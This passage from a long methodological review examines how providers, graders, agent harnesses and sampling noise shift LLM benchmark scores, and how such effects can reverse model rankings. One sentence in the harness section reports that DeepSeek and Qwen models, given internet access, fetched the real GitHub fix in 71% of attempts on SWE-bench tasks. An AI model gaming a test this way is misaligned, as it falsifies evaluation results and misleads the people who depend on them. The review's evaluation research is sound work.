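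- Some requests ran past the ten-minute timeout, and a few answers repeated themselves until they hit the limit.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted the question as wrong. That makes sense in a test of providers, but it would exaggerate the problem in a test of models, so Epoch AI resolves such errors before reporting its public results. Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times and has people review any requests that still fail. Error handling is therefore part of the set-up, and a harness that scores a failed connection as a wrong answer without reporting it measures the provider as well as the model.

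The interface used to connect to a model can also change its score. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one that most evaluators use on tau-bench, which tests how an agent deals with simulated customers. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both are agent tests, in which the model and the harness exchange many messages, so a mismatch has many chances to lower the score.

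#### One model at many providers

Results for gpt-oss-120b show that provider effects can be large and persistent. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test that Artificial Analysis ran in August 2025, days after the model's release. The test ran AIME 2025 at each provider 32 times, with reasoning effort set to high. The median score was 93.3% (28 of 30 questions) at six providers, but 80% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed versions of open models.

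Azure's engineers traced their low score to an old version of the serving software, which did not apply the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at medium effort. After they updated it, Azure's median rose to 93.3%, a gain of four questions with no change to the model. The harness had requested high effort throughout, so a methods section that correctly recorded the requested setting would not have revealed the problem.

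A year later Artificial Analysis (2026) turned this kind of test into a regular measurement, the Endpoint Accuracy Index. An endpoint is one provider's version of a model. The company runs the official model on its own machines, following the developer's instructions, to get reference scores. It then gives each endpoint three tests: 500 tasks in which the model has to call software tools, 250 text-only HLE questions, and 25 questions about long documents. It repeats each test several times, divides the endpoint's score on each test by the reference score, and averages the three ratios.

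Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on the tool tasks, against 37% for the reference. That is 59% of the reference score, so such an endpoint would have an index of 86% if it matched the reference on the other two tests. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* counts an endpoint as equal to the reference if the 95% confidence interval around its result includes 100%. The interval allows for uncertainty in both the endpoint's runs and the reference's.

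By this measure, gpt-oss-120b's performance still depended heavily on the provider a year after its release. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* lists results for 16 endpoints, from 70% of the reference at Cloudflare to 101% at Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock had been among the weaker endpoints in 2025. Seven endpoints were at 97% or above and seven were below 90%. The cheapest provider, CoreWeave, was at 98%, so a low price need not mean a worse version of the model.

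Token limits lowered scores most for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. On the HLE questions, its most restrictive endpoints scored half of the reference or less. The lowest-scoring endpoints for both GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many output tokens as the reference. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference, and DeepSeek's own scored slightly above it. Artificial Analysis chose harder questions than average for the HLE set, partly because they separate endpoints better, so the full exam would probably show smaller gaps.

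Providers also save memory by quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits each. Li and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of three small models in 54 matched tests. The median difference was 1.7 points, but five differences exceeded 5 points and the largest was 20.7. The order of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 rankings. A loss equal to the median would be too small to detect on AIME, but it would be risky to assume that every model loses so little.

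### Graders

A grader can reject a correct answer because of its form, or accept a response that never gave a proper answer. The table shows how four kinds of grader would mark three responses to a question whose reference answer is 0.5, where the prompt requires the final answer in a box.

| Response | Last number in the text | Exact text in the box | Symbolic check of the box | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
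| A boxed 1/2 | Wrong (it reads the 2) | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "The answer is one half", with no box | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Text that breaks off just after an intermediate step, "a = 0.5" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The last response deserves no credit because the model had not finished. *What Broke & Why* calls credit for such responses phantom points and prefers a strict rule that accepts only boxed answers. But a strict rule also rejects some correct answers, as the first two rows show, and can produce the low baselines that Chandak and colleagues criticise.

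Preet and colleagues asked for the answer in a fixed computer-readable format and, if none could be found, asked the model again, for up to three attempts in total. Some techniques tell the model to work through example problems first, so their program takes the last answer in that format to avoid grading an example.

A symbolic check converts both answers into mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal, for instance by checking whether their difference simplifies to zero. It can therefore match 1/√2 with √2/2, even though the text differs. Math-Verify is a widely used tool of this type, and Hochlehnert and colleagues used a similar one, built into lighteval, for their comparisons.

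Good rule-based grading does about as well as a model grader. On the MATH test, Hua and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.96 between model rankings under different prompts with either grader. Rule-based grading needs an answer that a program can parse, so it suits mathematics but fails on names, explanations and most of the humanities.

#### Model graders and HLE

HLE mixes all of these answer types, which is why Phan and colleagues used a model, o3-mini, to grade the answers. This task is much easier than the exam because o3-mini is not allowed to solve the problems itself. It only has to recognise that two expressions are equivalent or that two names refer to the same compound.

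Without that ban, a grader that made the same mistake as the model under test might accept the wrong answer. The instructions still leave some room for judgement because they do not fix the margin for numerical answers, so two graders could follow them and disagree about whether 3.1 matches 3.14.

Changing the grader often makes little difference to scores. Hua and colleagues regraded seven models' ARC-Challenge answers with GPT-4o-mini instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Average accuracy moved by less than 0.8 points for every model, and by no more than about 0.2 for six of the seven. But multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, and the wording of the grader's prompt can matter more on other tests.

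*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares five wordings of a grader's prompt on answers from four models. Models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings on SQuAD v2, which tests reading comprehension, but in none on MT-Bench, which rates conversations. This is odd, because SQuAD v2 is the test with checkable answers. The rankings used 100 answers per task, with averages over three such samples, so a few changed marks could have reordered the models on SQuAD v2 if their scores were close.

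When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its Intelligence Index on August 6, 2026, it changed the grader for three benchmarks, which amounted to a large test of grader effects. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, replaced GPT-4o on HLE and two other models on the long-document and factual-knowledge benchmarks. Most models' index scores changed by less than one point, and the same models stayed at the top. The largest change was a gain of 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

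Scores rose slightly overall, and Artificial Analysis attributed the rise to more robust grading. The old graders had presumably rejected some correct answers. The same update introduced a new version of a test about banking customers, which corrected that test's grading, so the new graders on the other three tests may not explain the whole rise.

Index points also understate changes on individual tests. At HLE-Diamond's current weight, a shift of several points on that test could move the index by less than one point. HLE scores from before August 2026 come from at least two graders. Phan and colleagues used o3-mini and Artificial Analysis used GPT-4o, so anyone comparing scores from the two sources is comparing graders as well as models.

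### When the set-up decides which model wins

A change of a few points does no harm to a comparison if it affects both models equally. The more serious possibility is that one set-up favours model A and another favours model B. Li and colleagues give a simple way to check for this. Run both models in every configuration on an agreed list, and count the configurations in which A scores higher (N₊), those in which B scores higher (N₋) and the ties. Then calculate

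ρ = min(N₊, N₋) / N

where N is the total number of configurations. If ρ is zero, one of the models never loses, and no choice from the list can reverse the result. If ρ is above zero, at least one configuration puts A ahead and another puts B ahead. The largest possible value is 0.5, when each model wins half of the configurations.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on five tests of truthfulness, bias and refusals. These tests measure alignment, not reasoning, but reasoning benchmarks involve the same choices. The list combined four prompt templates, three decoding settings and zero, three or five worked examples to make 36 configurations in which the model writes an answer. Another 12 configurations scored the options by their probabilities. The table gives the highest ρ for any pair of models and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

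| Test | What it measures | Configurations | Highest ρ | Rankings seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Recognising implicit hate speech | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations ranked one pair of models differently from the majority. On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the configuration. Only one of those rankings required a temperature of 0.7, which is less usual for this test.

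Part of the instability comes from mixing configurations in which the model wrote its answer with configurations that used probabilities. On TruthfulQA, the highest ρ fell to 36.1% among the 36 written-answer configurations and was zero among the 12 that used probabilities. On BBQ, it fell from 43.8% to 25% for written answers. It did not fall on ToxiGen and XSTest, so changes to the prompt, the worked examples and the temperature were enough to reverse the result on those two benchmarks.

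The check's weakness is that it counts any lead, however small. With about 295 questions per test, a one-question lead is 0.3 points, so two equally good models would trade places across configurations by luck alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a positive ρ proves that a reversal exists but not that it is large. For some models, however, the swings were far too large to be luck. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14% to 69%, depending on the configuration.

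Their own harness was another example. An early version shortened long prompts by removing text from the end, which sometimes deleted the test question. Correcting this and seven other faults changed one score by 51 points. The problem would not have been visible in the results table, because the models still produced answers and the harness still produced scores.

Li and colleagues chose the 48 configurations themselves, and a careful evaluator would not treat them all as equally sensible. But each setting had some precedent, and a published comparison usually reports the result from only one configuration. If the other reasonable configurations would have given the opposite result, the claim that A beats B holds only for the one used.

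### Larger and newer models

Li and colleagues also repeated a small part of the experiment with larger versions of two of their models. They kept only two prompts, used greedy decoding with no worked examples, and scored the answers both ways where the test allowed it. The table shows the gap in points between the highest and lowest score.

| Test | Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B | Yi-1.5, 9B to 34B |
|---|---|---|
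| ToxiGen | 21.7 to 3.7 | 10.2 to 4.2 |
| XSTest | 34.6 to 6.8 | 13.9 to 2.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1.4 to 0.0 | 2.0 to 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.4 to 63.1 | 21.7 to 27.5 |
| BBQ | 44.5 to 46.2 | 41.1 to 44.2 |

The larger model was much less sensitive on three tests and slightly more sensitive on the other two, TruthfulQA and BBQ. On those two, the smaller Qwen model's score also depended most on whether the harness read a written answer or compared probabilities, with gaps of up to 47 points on TruthfulQA and 27 on BBQ. A more capable model can cope with an awkward prompt, but it can't make two different scoring methods give the same result. Both model families showed the same split between tests, but two families are too few to establish a trend.

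The evidence suggests that prompt wording once changed scores on reasoning tests by tens of points, but that its effect is now hard to detect for current reasoning models on simple question-and-answer tests. Much of the earlier effect came from scoring methods that missed correct answers, so better grading explains part of the decline.

The effect of temperature is harder to judge. Hochlehnert and colleagues found large effects, but in models far smaller than today's leading ones, and Epoch AI's test on gpt-oss changed temperature and prompt together on a single benchmark. For some commercial models, such as o1 and o3-mini, the developer fixes the temperature, so evaluators can't change it.

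Token limits and reasoning effort now matter more, because current models write far more before they answer and lose more points when they are cut off. The choice of provider also still affects scores. Epoch AI found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which is a problem because independent evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out. On agent tests, the scaffold can still change a score by more than ten points.

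When two sources report different GPQA Diamond or HLE scores for a current model, the exact wording of the prompt is therefore less likely to explain the difference than the reasoning effort, the token limit, the share of answers that reached that limit, the provider or the grader.

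## Whether models should share one harness or each use its best

On an agent test, the harness supplies the tools, returns error messages, shortens the conversation when it gets too long, and determines when the run ends. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI do all of this, and most researchers now call the whole product a harness. An evaluator comparing two models can run both in the same harness or run each in the one that suits it best.

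Epoch AI thinks the choice depends on the purpose. It considers a standard harness usually good enough for comparing models, such as mini-SWE-agent, a small program that gives the model only a command line. It recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the strongest systems can do.

When two models share a harness, different software can't explain a gap between their scores, but the harness may happen to suit one of them better. Each model can perform at its best with its own harness, but its score then also reflects the work of the engineers who built that harness. Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for each model can turn into tuning it to the test.

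Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept either a shared harness or a grid in which every model runs in several harnesses, as long as evaluators disclose which they used. They argue that evaluators can't assume harness effects cancel out over many benchmarks, because nothing makes those effects average to zero.

### How much the harness changes a score

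Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues restate these figures as percentage points, the usual unit for leaderboard differences. If they are relative changes instead, the differences are smaller, since 11% of a score of 70% is about eight points. Both figures are maximums, so a typical change of scaffold matters less. The 23-point gap that MiniMax reported on tau-bench came from changing the interface to the model, so it is not evidence about scaffolds.

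Zhang, Xu and colleagues also collect larger gaps. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold built for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. In the standard scaffold, the top six models were within 4.9 points of each other.

Some gaps of this kind may reflect only how well someone connected the harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. They also note that most comparisons rest on one run per combination, although ten runs of an unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points.

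Their own experiment therefore compares each change of harness with a rerun in the same harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on 447 other tasks. They blocked internet access because, in early runs that allowed it, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

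On the hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating a run with nothing changed. On the larger set, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses. The four models also ranked in the same order in all three harnesses.

Two models were notable exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 70.1% on the larger set in OpenCode, but 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. Its lower score in OpenCode was associated with answers that hit the output limit, which OpenCode did not continue. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the other 447.

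### Close models and distant ones

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree on whether the model or the harness affects scores more. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in its developer's own harness. The range of the model effects was 5.2 times that of the harness effects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as the model.

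The difference comes largely from what each team chose to compare. Shi and colleagues' models ranged from the tiny GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, and harnesses that ranged from a bare loop to one with self-checks and error recovery. Moving from the barest to the fullest harness added 8.5 to 13 points, while models in the same harness differed by at most 5. The harness therefore matters when comparing the top three models on a leaderboard, though someone choosing between a small model and a large one can mostly ignore it.

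Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report that two models swapped order in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three harnesses allow at most six swaps, and chance alone would produce an average of 4.5 if the models were equally good.

### Why a harness suits one model better than another

In other experiments, the choice of harness changed the gap between models much more. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the same 45 software tasks, four times in each of four harnesses. In OpenCode, MiniMax M3 solved 62.8% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 32.2%. In Codex CLI, MiniMax solved 30.6% and DeepSeek 36.1%. DeepSeek's lead in Codex CLI is small for a test of 45 tasks, but MiniMax's 30-point lead in OpenCode clearly depended on the harness.

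The causes are often small design decisions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, traced several in a study of 22 combinations of model and harness on three benchmarks:

- A harness called PI sets no time limit on commands. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits and did well there, but 34 runs across the models got stuck waiting for a final command that never finished.
- OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert.
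- When an answer hits the output limit, PI ends the run, OpenHands continues, and a harness called openJiuwen asks the model to carry on from its partial reasoning.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers ten models and seven harnesses on office and software tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 out of 100 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose, where it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose does not have. Other models read the files through the command line, so the low score reflects a weakness in Qwen that only some harnesses expose.

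How the harness manages a long conversation also affects scores. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed one harness so that it shortened old tool results and responded when the model got stuck. The number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. The conversation had to fit into about 20,000 tokens, so the effect would probably be smaller for models with much longer context windows.

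It is unclear whether stronger models depend less on their harness. They did in Yao and colleagues' study, where scores varied across harnesses by 39.2 points for Qwen, the weakest model, and by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine others. But *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a pre-registered study of five models on questions for general-purpose assistants, found the largest gap between harnesses for Claude Opus, at 28 points on the harder questions.

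Published scores can't settle whether models should share one harness or each use its best. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, and only from 73.2% to 77.6% for "Claude Opus 4/4.5". That label covers two models, so the narrower range is partly due to differences between them.

The effect also appears outside coding, though on less evidence. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests four models on banking conduct rules. One Qwen model ranked first when the harness included a reviewer and last when the model had to search for the bank's policy, but the confidence intervals of models ranked next to each other overlapped. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point swing for GPT-4o on tau-bench, a difference of four tasks out of 15.

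### What evaluators do in 2026

Artificial Analysis runs every model on a given benchmark in the same harness. It uses mini-swe-agent for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and for a scientific version of the same test. It uses Stirrup, its own harness, for FrontierCode 2.0 and its own office-work benchmark. Its mini-swe-agent set-up always shows the model the full transcript, never a summary. That treats every model alike, but it may lower the scores of models that work better with summaries.

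The same choice arises on tests without an agent. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests models with questions about long professional documents. Surge AI sends each PDF to the model developer's own document feature. Artificial Analysis extracts the text and adds page images for models that can read them, because it wants to compare models rather than the products built on them. The two companies also use different graders, and Artificial Analysis says their scores are not directly comparable. Surge AI's score is closer to the performance a customer would get by uploading a PDF.

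OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to decide what they want to claim before they choose a harness. It distinguishes three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use | Tools, effort, tokens, cost and time, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for real use |
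| One system outperforms another | One shared harness, or a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance | Tasks, grading, budget and known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand attack | A set-up that produces the strongest credible attack | The attacker's methods, budget and harness, and the safeguards tested |

OpenAI wants evaluators to label a result as a comparison of systems if each system had its own optimised set-up, and to disclose any change of harness between evaluations. It cites METR, which retested models after moving to new evaluation software, as an example of good practice. OpenAI also warns that a standard harness can understate what a model can do. GPT-5.5, for instance, did better on long cybersecurity exercises when the harness condensed the earlier conversation.

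These rules are sensible and match Epoch AI's advice, but OpenAI has an interest in the details. It suggests its own Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for coding and asks outside evaluators to run OpenAI models in Codex at least as a baseline. In *When Agents Fail*, Kimi K2.7 solved 10.6% of the software tasks in Codex CLI and 48.9% in OpenCode, so a comparison in Codex CLI would have seriously disadvantaged Kimi. But on a test of long-context planning, all four models scored best in Codex CLI. The baseline request is easier to defend, since a baseline only has to set a lower bound on what a model can do. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex.

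### Reporting both scores

One compromise is to publish two scores for each model, one from a shared harness and one from the model's best harness. Results from Li, Zhou and colleagues show how this would work for two leading models. They ran both models in four shared harnesses and each model in its developer's own harness. The table gives the scores, in percent, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 and on TUA-Bench, a set of 120 general computer-use tasks done through a terminal.

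| Test | Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 | OpenHands for both | 57.1 | 49.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | PI for both | 30.2 | 60.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Best for each | 57.1 (OpenHands) | 60.3 (PI) |
| TUA-Bench | OpenHands for both | 65.2 | 61.0 |
| TUA-Bench | PI for both | 58.2 | 65.4 |
| TUA-Bench | Best for each | 68.9 (Claude Code) | 66.4 (openJiuwen) |

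Suppose an evaluator had picked OpenHands as the shared harness for Terminal-Bench 4. Claude would lead on the shared score and GPT on the best-harness score. The shared score supports the claim that Claude solves more of these tasks than GPT in OpenHands, which helps a company that already uses OpenHands choose a model. The best-harness score supports the claim that GPT in PI does at least about as well as any Claude system in the study. Neither score shows that one model is better in general.

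The models' ranking also depends on which harness they share. GPT led in the other three shared harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4, so publishing a score from only one shared harness would leave out this change in ranking. On TUA-Bench, GPT led when both models used PI, but Claude led when each used its best harness.

If we treat the two scores on Terminal-Bench 4 as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 9 points. Chance could therefore explain Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands and GPT's 3-point lead in the best-harness row, but not GPT's 30-point lead in PI.

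The best-harness score also tends to be too high, because picking the highest of several scores favors scores raised by luck. If a model were equally good in five harnesses, and luck varied each score with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 3.5 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

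Yao and colleagues found that choosing a separate harness for each of ten models raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points over the best single harness for all ten. It barely changed the average score with partial credit. *When Agents Fail* used the results of two models to choose a harness for a third. This led to OpenCode every time, which was the best choice for two of the three models and nearly the best for the other. A shared harness therefore need not lower most models' scores much, provided the evaluator first checks it on several models and doesn't just adopt one developer's product.

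Testing models on two or three shared harnesses, fixed in advance, would be a better way to compare them than reporting one score from a shared harness and one from each model's best harness. If the same model leads on all the shared harnesses, the choice of harness probably doesn't explain its lead. Best-harness scores are still the right way to judge whether any available system can do a task.

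Papers on training methods also need this check, because a model can learn habits specific to one harness. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on examples from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen's own harness and by 22.6 points in Codex. A paper that tested only in Codex could have attributed most of the 22.6-point gain to better reasoning, when the model may mainly have learned to use an unfamiliar harness.

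## Whether reported gains exceed noise and weak baselines

Even when models are tested in the same harness, a method that adds nothing can appear to raise scores. The model may happen to generate more correct answers than usual, the test may happen to include questions that suit it, or its training run may turn out unusually well. The score reported for the model before training may also be too low. Rerunning the test helps only with chance variation in the model's answers.

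### Luck in the answers

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, changing only the random seed. Six have 1.5 billion parameters. One of these is R1-Distill, which DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the other five are versions that other teams trained further with reinforcement learning. The remaining three models have 7 billion parameters and were trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions.

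Hochlehnert and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs, because independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their main results, most standard deviations are between 3 and 7 points on AIME 2024 and below 2 on the much larger MATH-500.

They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests, because averages of one or two runs still varied widely.

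The scores of answering procedures also vary between runs. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten procedures on GPT-4.1 Nano and, separately, 12 models with a plain prompt. Each combination was run 30 times on six tasks, including HLE. On HotpotQA, where a question needs facts from several articles, the best procedure beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs.

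That lead is probably real. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a 77% win rate implies a true gap of about three-quarters of the standard error of a single-run comparison. With 30 runs of each procedure, the same gap would be about four standard errors. A researcher who ran each procedure only once would still get the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

Potatmitis and colleagues also tried to reduce the variation, but scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and better prompts and answer extraction raised the average scores without changing the spread. Repeating runs also doesn't correct errors in answer extraction. If the answer-matching pattern is faulty, the average of a hundred runs will be very precise but still wrong.

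### Luck in the questions

Let pᵢ be the chance that a model answers question i correctly. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

Var(score) = [ Var(pᵢ) + E(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / K ] / n

The first term in the brackets measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and so how much the score depends on which questions are on the test. The second measures random variation in the model's answers. More runs shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both. With one run, the two terms add up to s(1 − s), where s is the average accuracy, and the formula reduces to the simpler one for a single run's standard error.

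Suppose an old method and a new one each score around 40% on 30 questions in a single run. Each score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or 8.9 points. If the two scores are independent, their difference has a standard error √2 times as large, or 12.6 points. A 5-point gain is therefore 0.4 standard errors, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about two-thirds of the time. For a 5-point gain to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the test would need about 740 questions, which is roughly the number in 25 years of AIME exams.

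Hochlehnert and colleagues found that R1-Distill averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. With both terms of the formula estimated from these figures, differences between questions account for about two-thirds of the single-run variance. Extra runs can reduce only the remaining third.

| Test | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions | 1 | 8.3 points |
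| 30 questions | 10 | 6.9 points |
| 30 questions | Unlimited | 6.7 points |
| 60 questions | 1 | 5.8 points |

One run on 60 questions would give a more precise estimate of a model's accuracy than any number of runs on 30. If a model solves a problem every time, another run on that problem adds almost no information about how it would do on others.

Noise from the choice of questions matters only if the claim goes beyond the test itself. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that randomness in the answers is the only noise when researchers care about those exact questions, as with a list of famous open problems. Most papers make a broader claim, such as better mathematical reasoning, so they need to account for both kinds of noise. In *What Broke & Why*, Luv Verma describes a 36-question test whose ranking changed when he expanded it to 500 questions.

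Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't avoid the problem. If the model then gives the same answer every time, each pᵢ becomes 0 or 1. The second term disappears, but the first grows, tripling from 1/12 to 1/4 in an example from Miller, and more runs can't reduce it.

### Comparing models question by question

Two models that take the same test face the same questions, so a hard set lowers both scores. Miller recommends using this by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. Equivalently,

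SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B) )

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across questions. If r is 0.5 in the earlier example, the standard error of the difference falls from 12.6 points to 8.9. The 5-point gain is still far too small to count for much.

Wang measured these errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, the standard error of the paired difference was usually close to that of a single model's score, as in this example. He also found that pairing removes so much of the error from the choice of questions that most of the remaining error usually comes from randomness in the models' answers. Repeated runs therefore reduce the error of a paired comparison much more than that of a single score.

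Wang's example is a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. The table shows roughly how large a difference must be to be significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | One answer per question | Averaged over many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

On a very small test, a modest gain isn't statistically significant even in a paired comparison. When each method answers each question once, only the questions that exactly one method gets right help to distinguish them. McNemar's exact test gives the probability that fair coin flips would divide those questions at least as unevenly. If the new method gains five questions and loses none, the p-value is 6.3%; if it gains six and loses none, the p-value is 3.1%. A method tested once on the 30-question AIME benchmark therefore has to gain at least six questions,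 or 20 points, to be significant at the 5% level.

*CircuitLens* (2026) reports significance tests for its method of choosing training data. On GSM8K, a large set of grade-school word problems, training on data chosen with this method led to a net 38 more solved problems than training on randomly chosen data (p = 0.0003). The differences on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench were not significant.

The usual error bars are also less reliable on small tests. They assume that average scores follow a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) guarantees only when there are enough questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked these error bars on simulated tests where the model's true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. With fewer questions, they contained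 it less often, and paired comparisons had the same problem.

The usual formula for standard error is least accurate near 0% and 100%. If a model answers all 30 AIME questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model is certain to do equally well on the next exam. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. For 30 right answers out of 30, the Wilson interval is 89% to 100%. For 12 out of 30, it is 25% to 58%, close to the usual interval of 22% to 58%. The correction therefore matters most for today's best models on nearly saturated tests. For paired results on small sets, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account.

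### Which methods kept their gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested 17 models trained with reinforcement learning and six they class as trained with supervised fine-tuning. They used the same harness throughout, with suitable prompts and the best sampling settings for each method, and averaged scores over ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on the larger tests. The table shows how many points some of these models gained over the model each started from.

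| Model | Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | Reinforcement | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | Reinforcement | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | Reinforcement | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | Reinforcement | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Reinforcement | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
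| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Reinforcement | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |
| s1.1 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Supervised | +6.7 | +13.7 | +3.7 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Supervised | +18.2 | +18.7 | +11.2 |

Random variation in the models' answers gives these AIME gains a standard error of at most 2.6 points. The choice of test questions adds further uncertainty, but calculating how much requires the results for each question.

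Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR was the only version of R1-Distill with robust gains. They seem to underrate FastCuRL, which scored higher than DeepScaleR on three of the six tests. DeepScaleR's clearest lead over FastCuRL is 3.3 points on AIME 2025, which is equivalent to one question and less than two standard errors. Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that the gains on AIME 2024 fall within the range of R1-Distill's single runs. But an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run, so the gains should be compared with a correspondingly narrower range.

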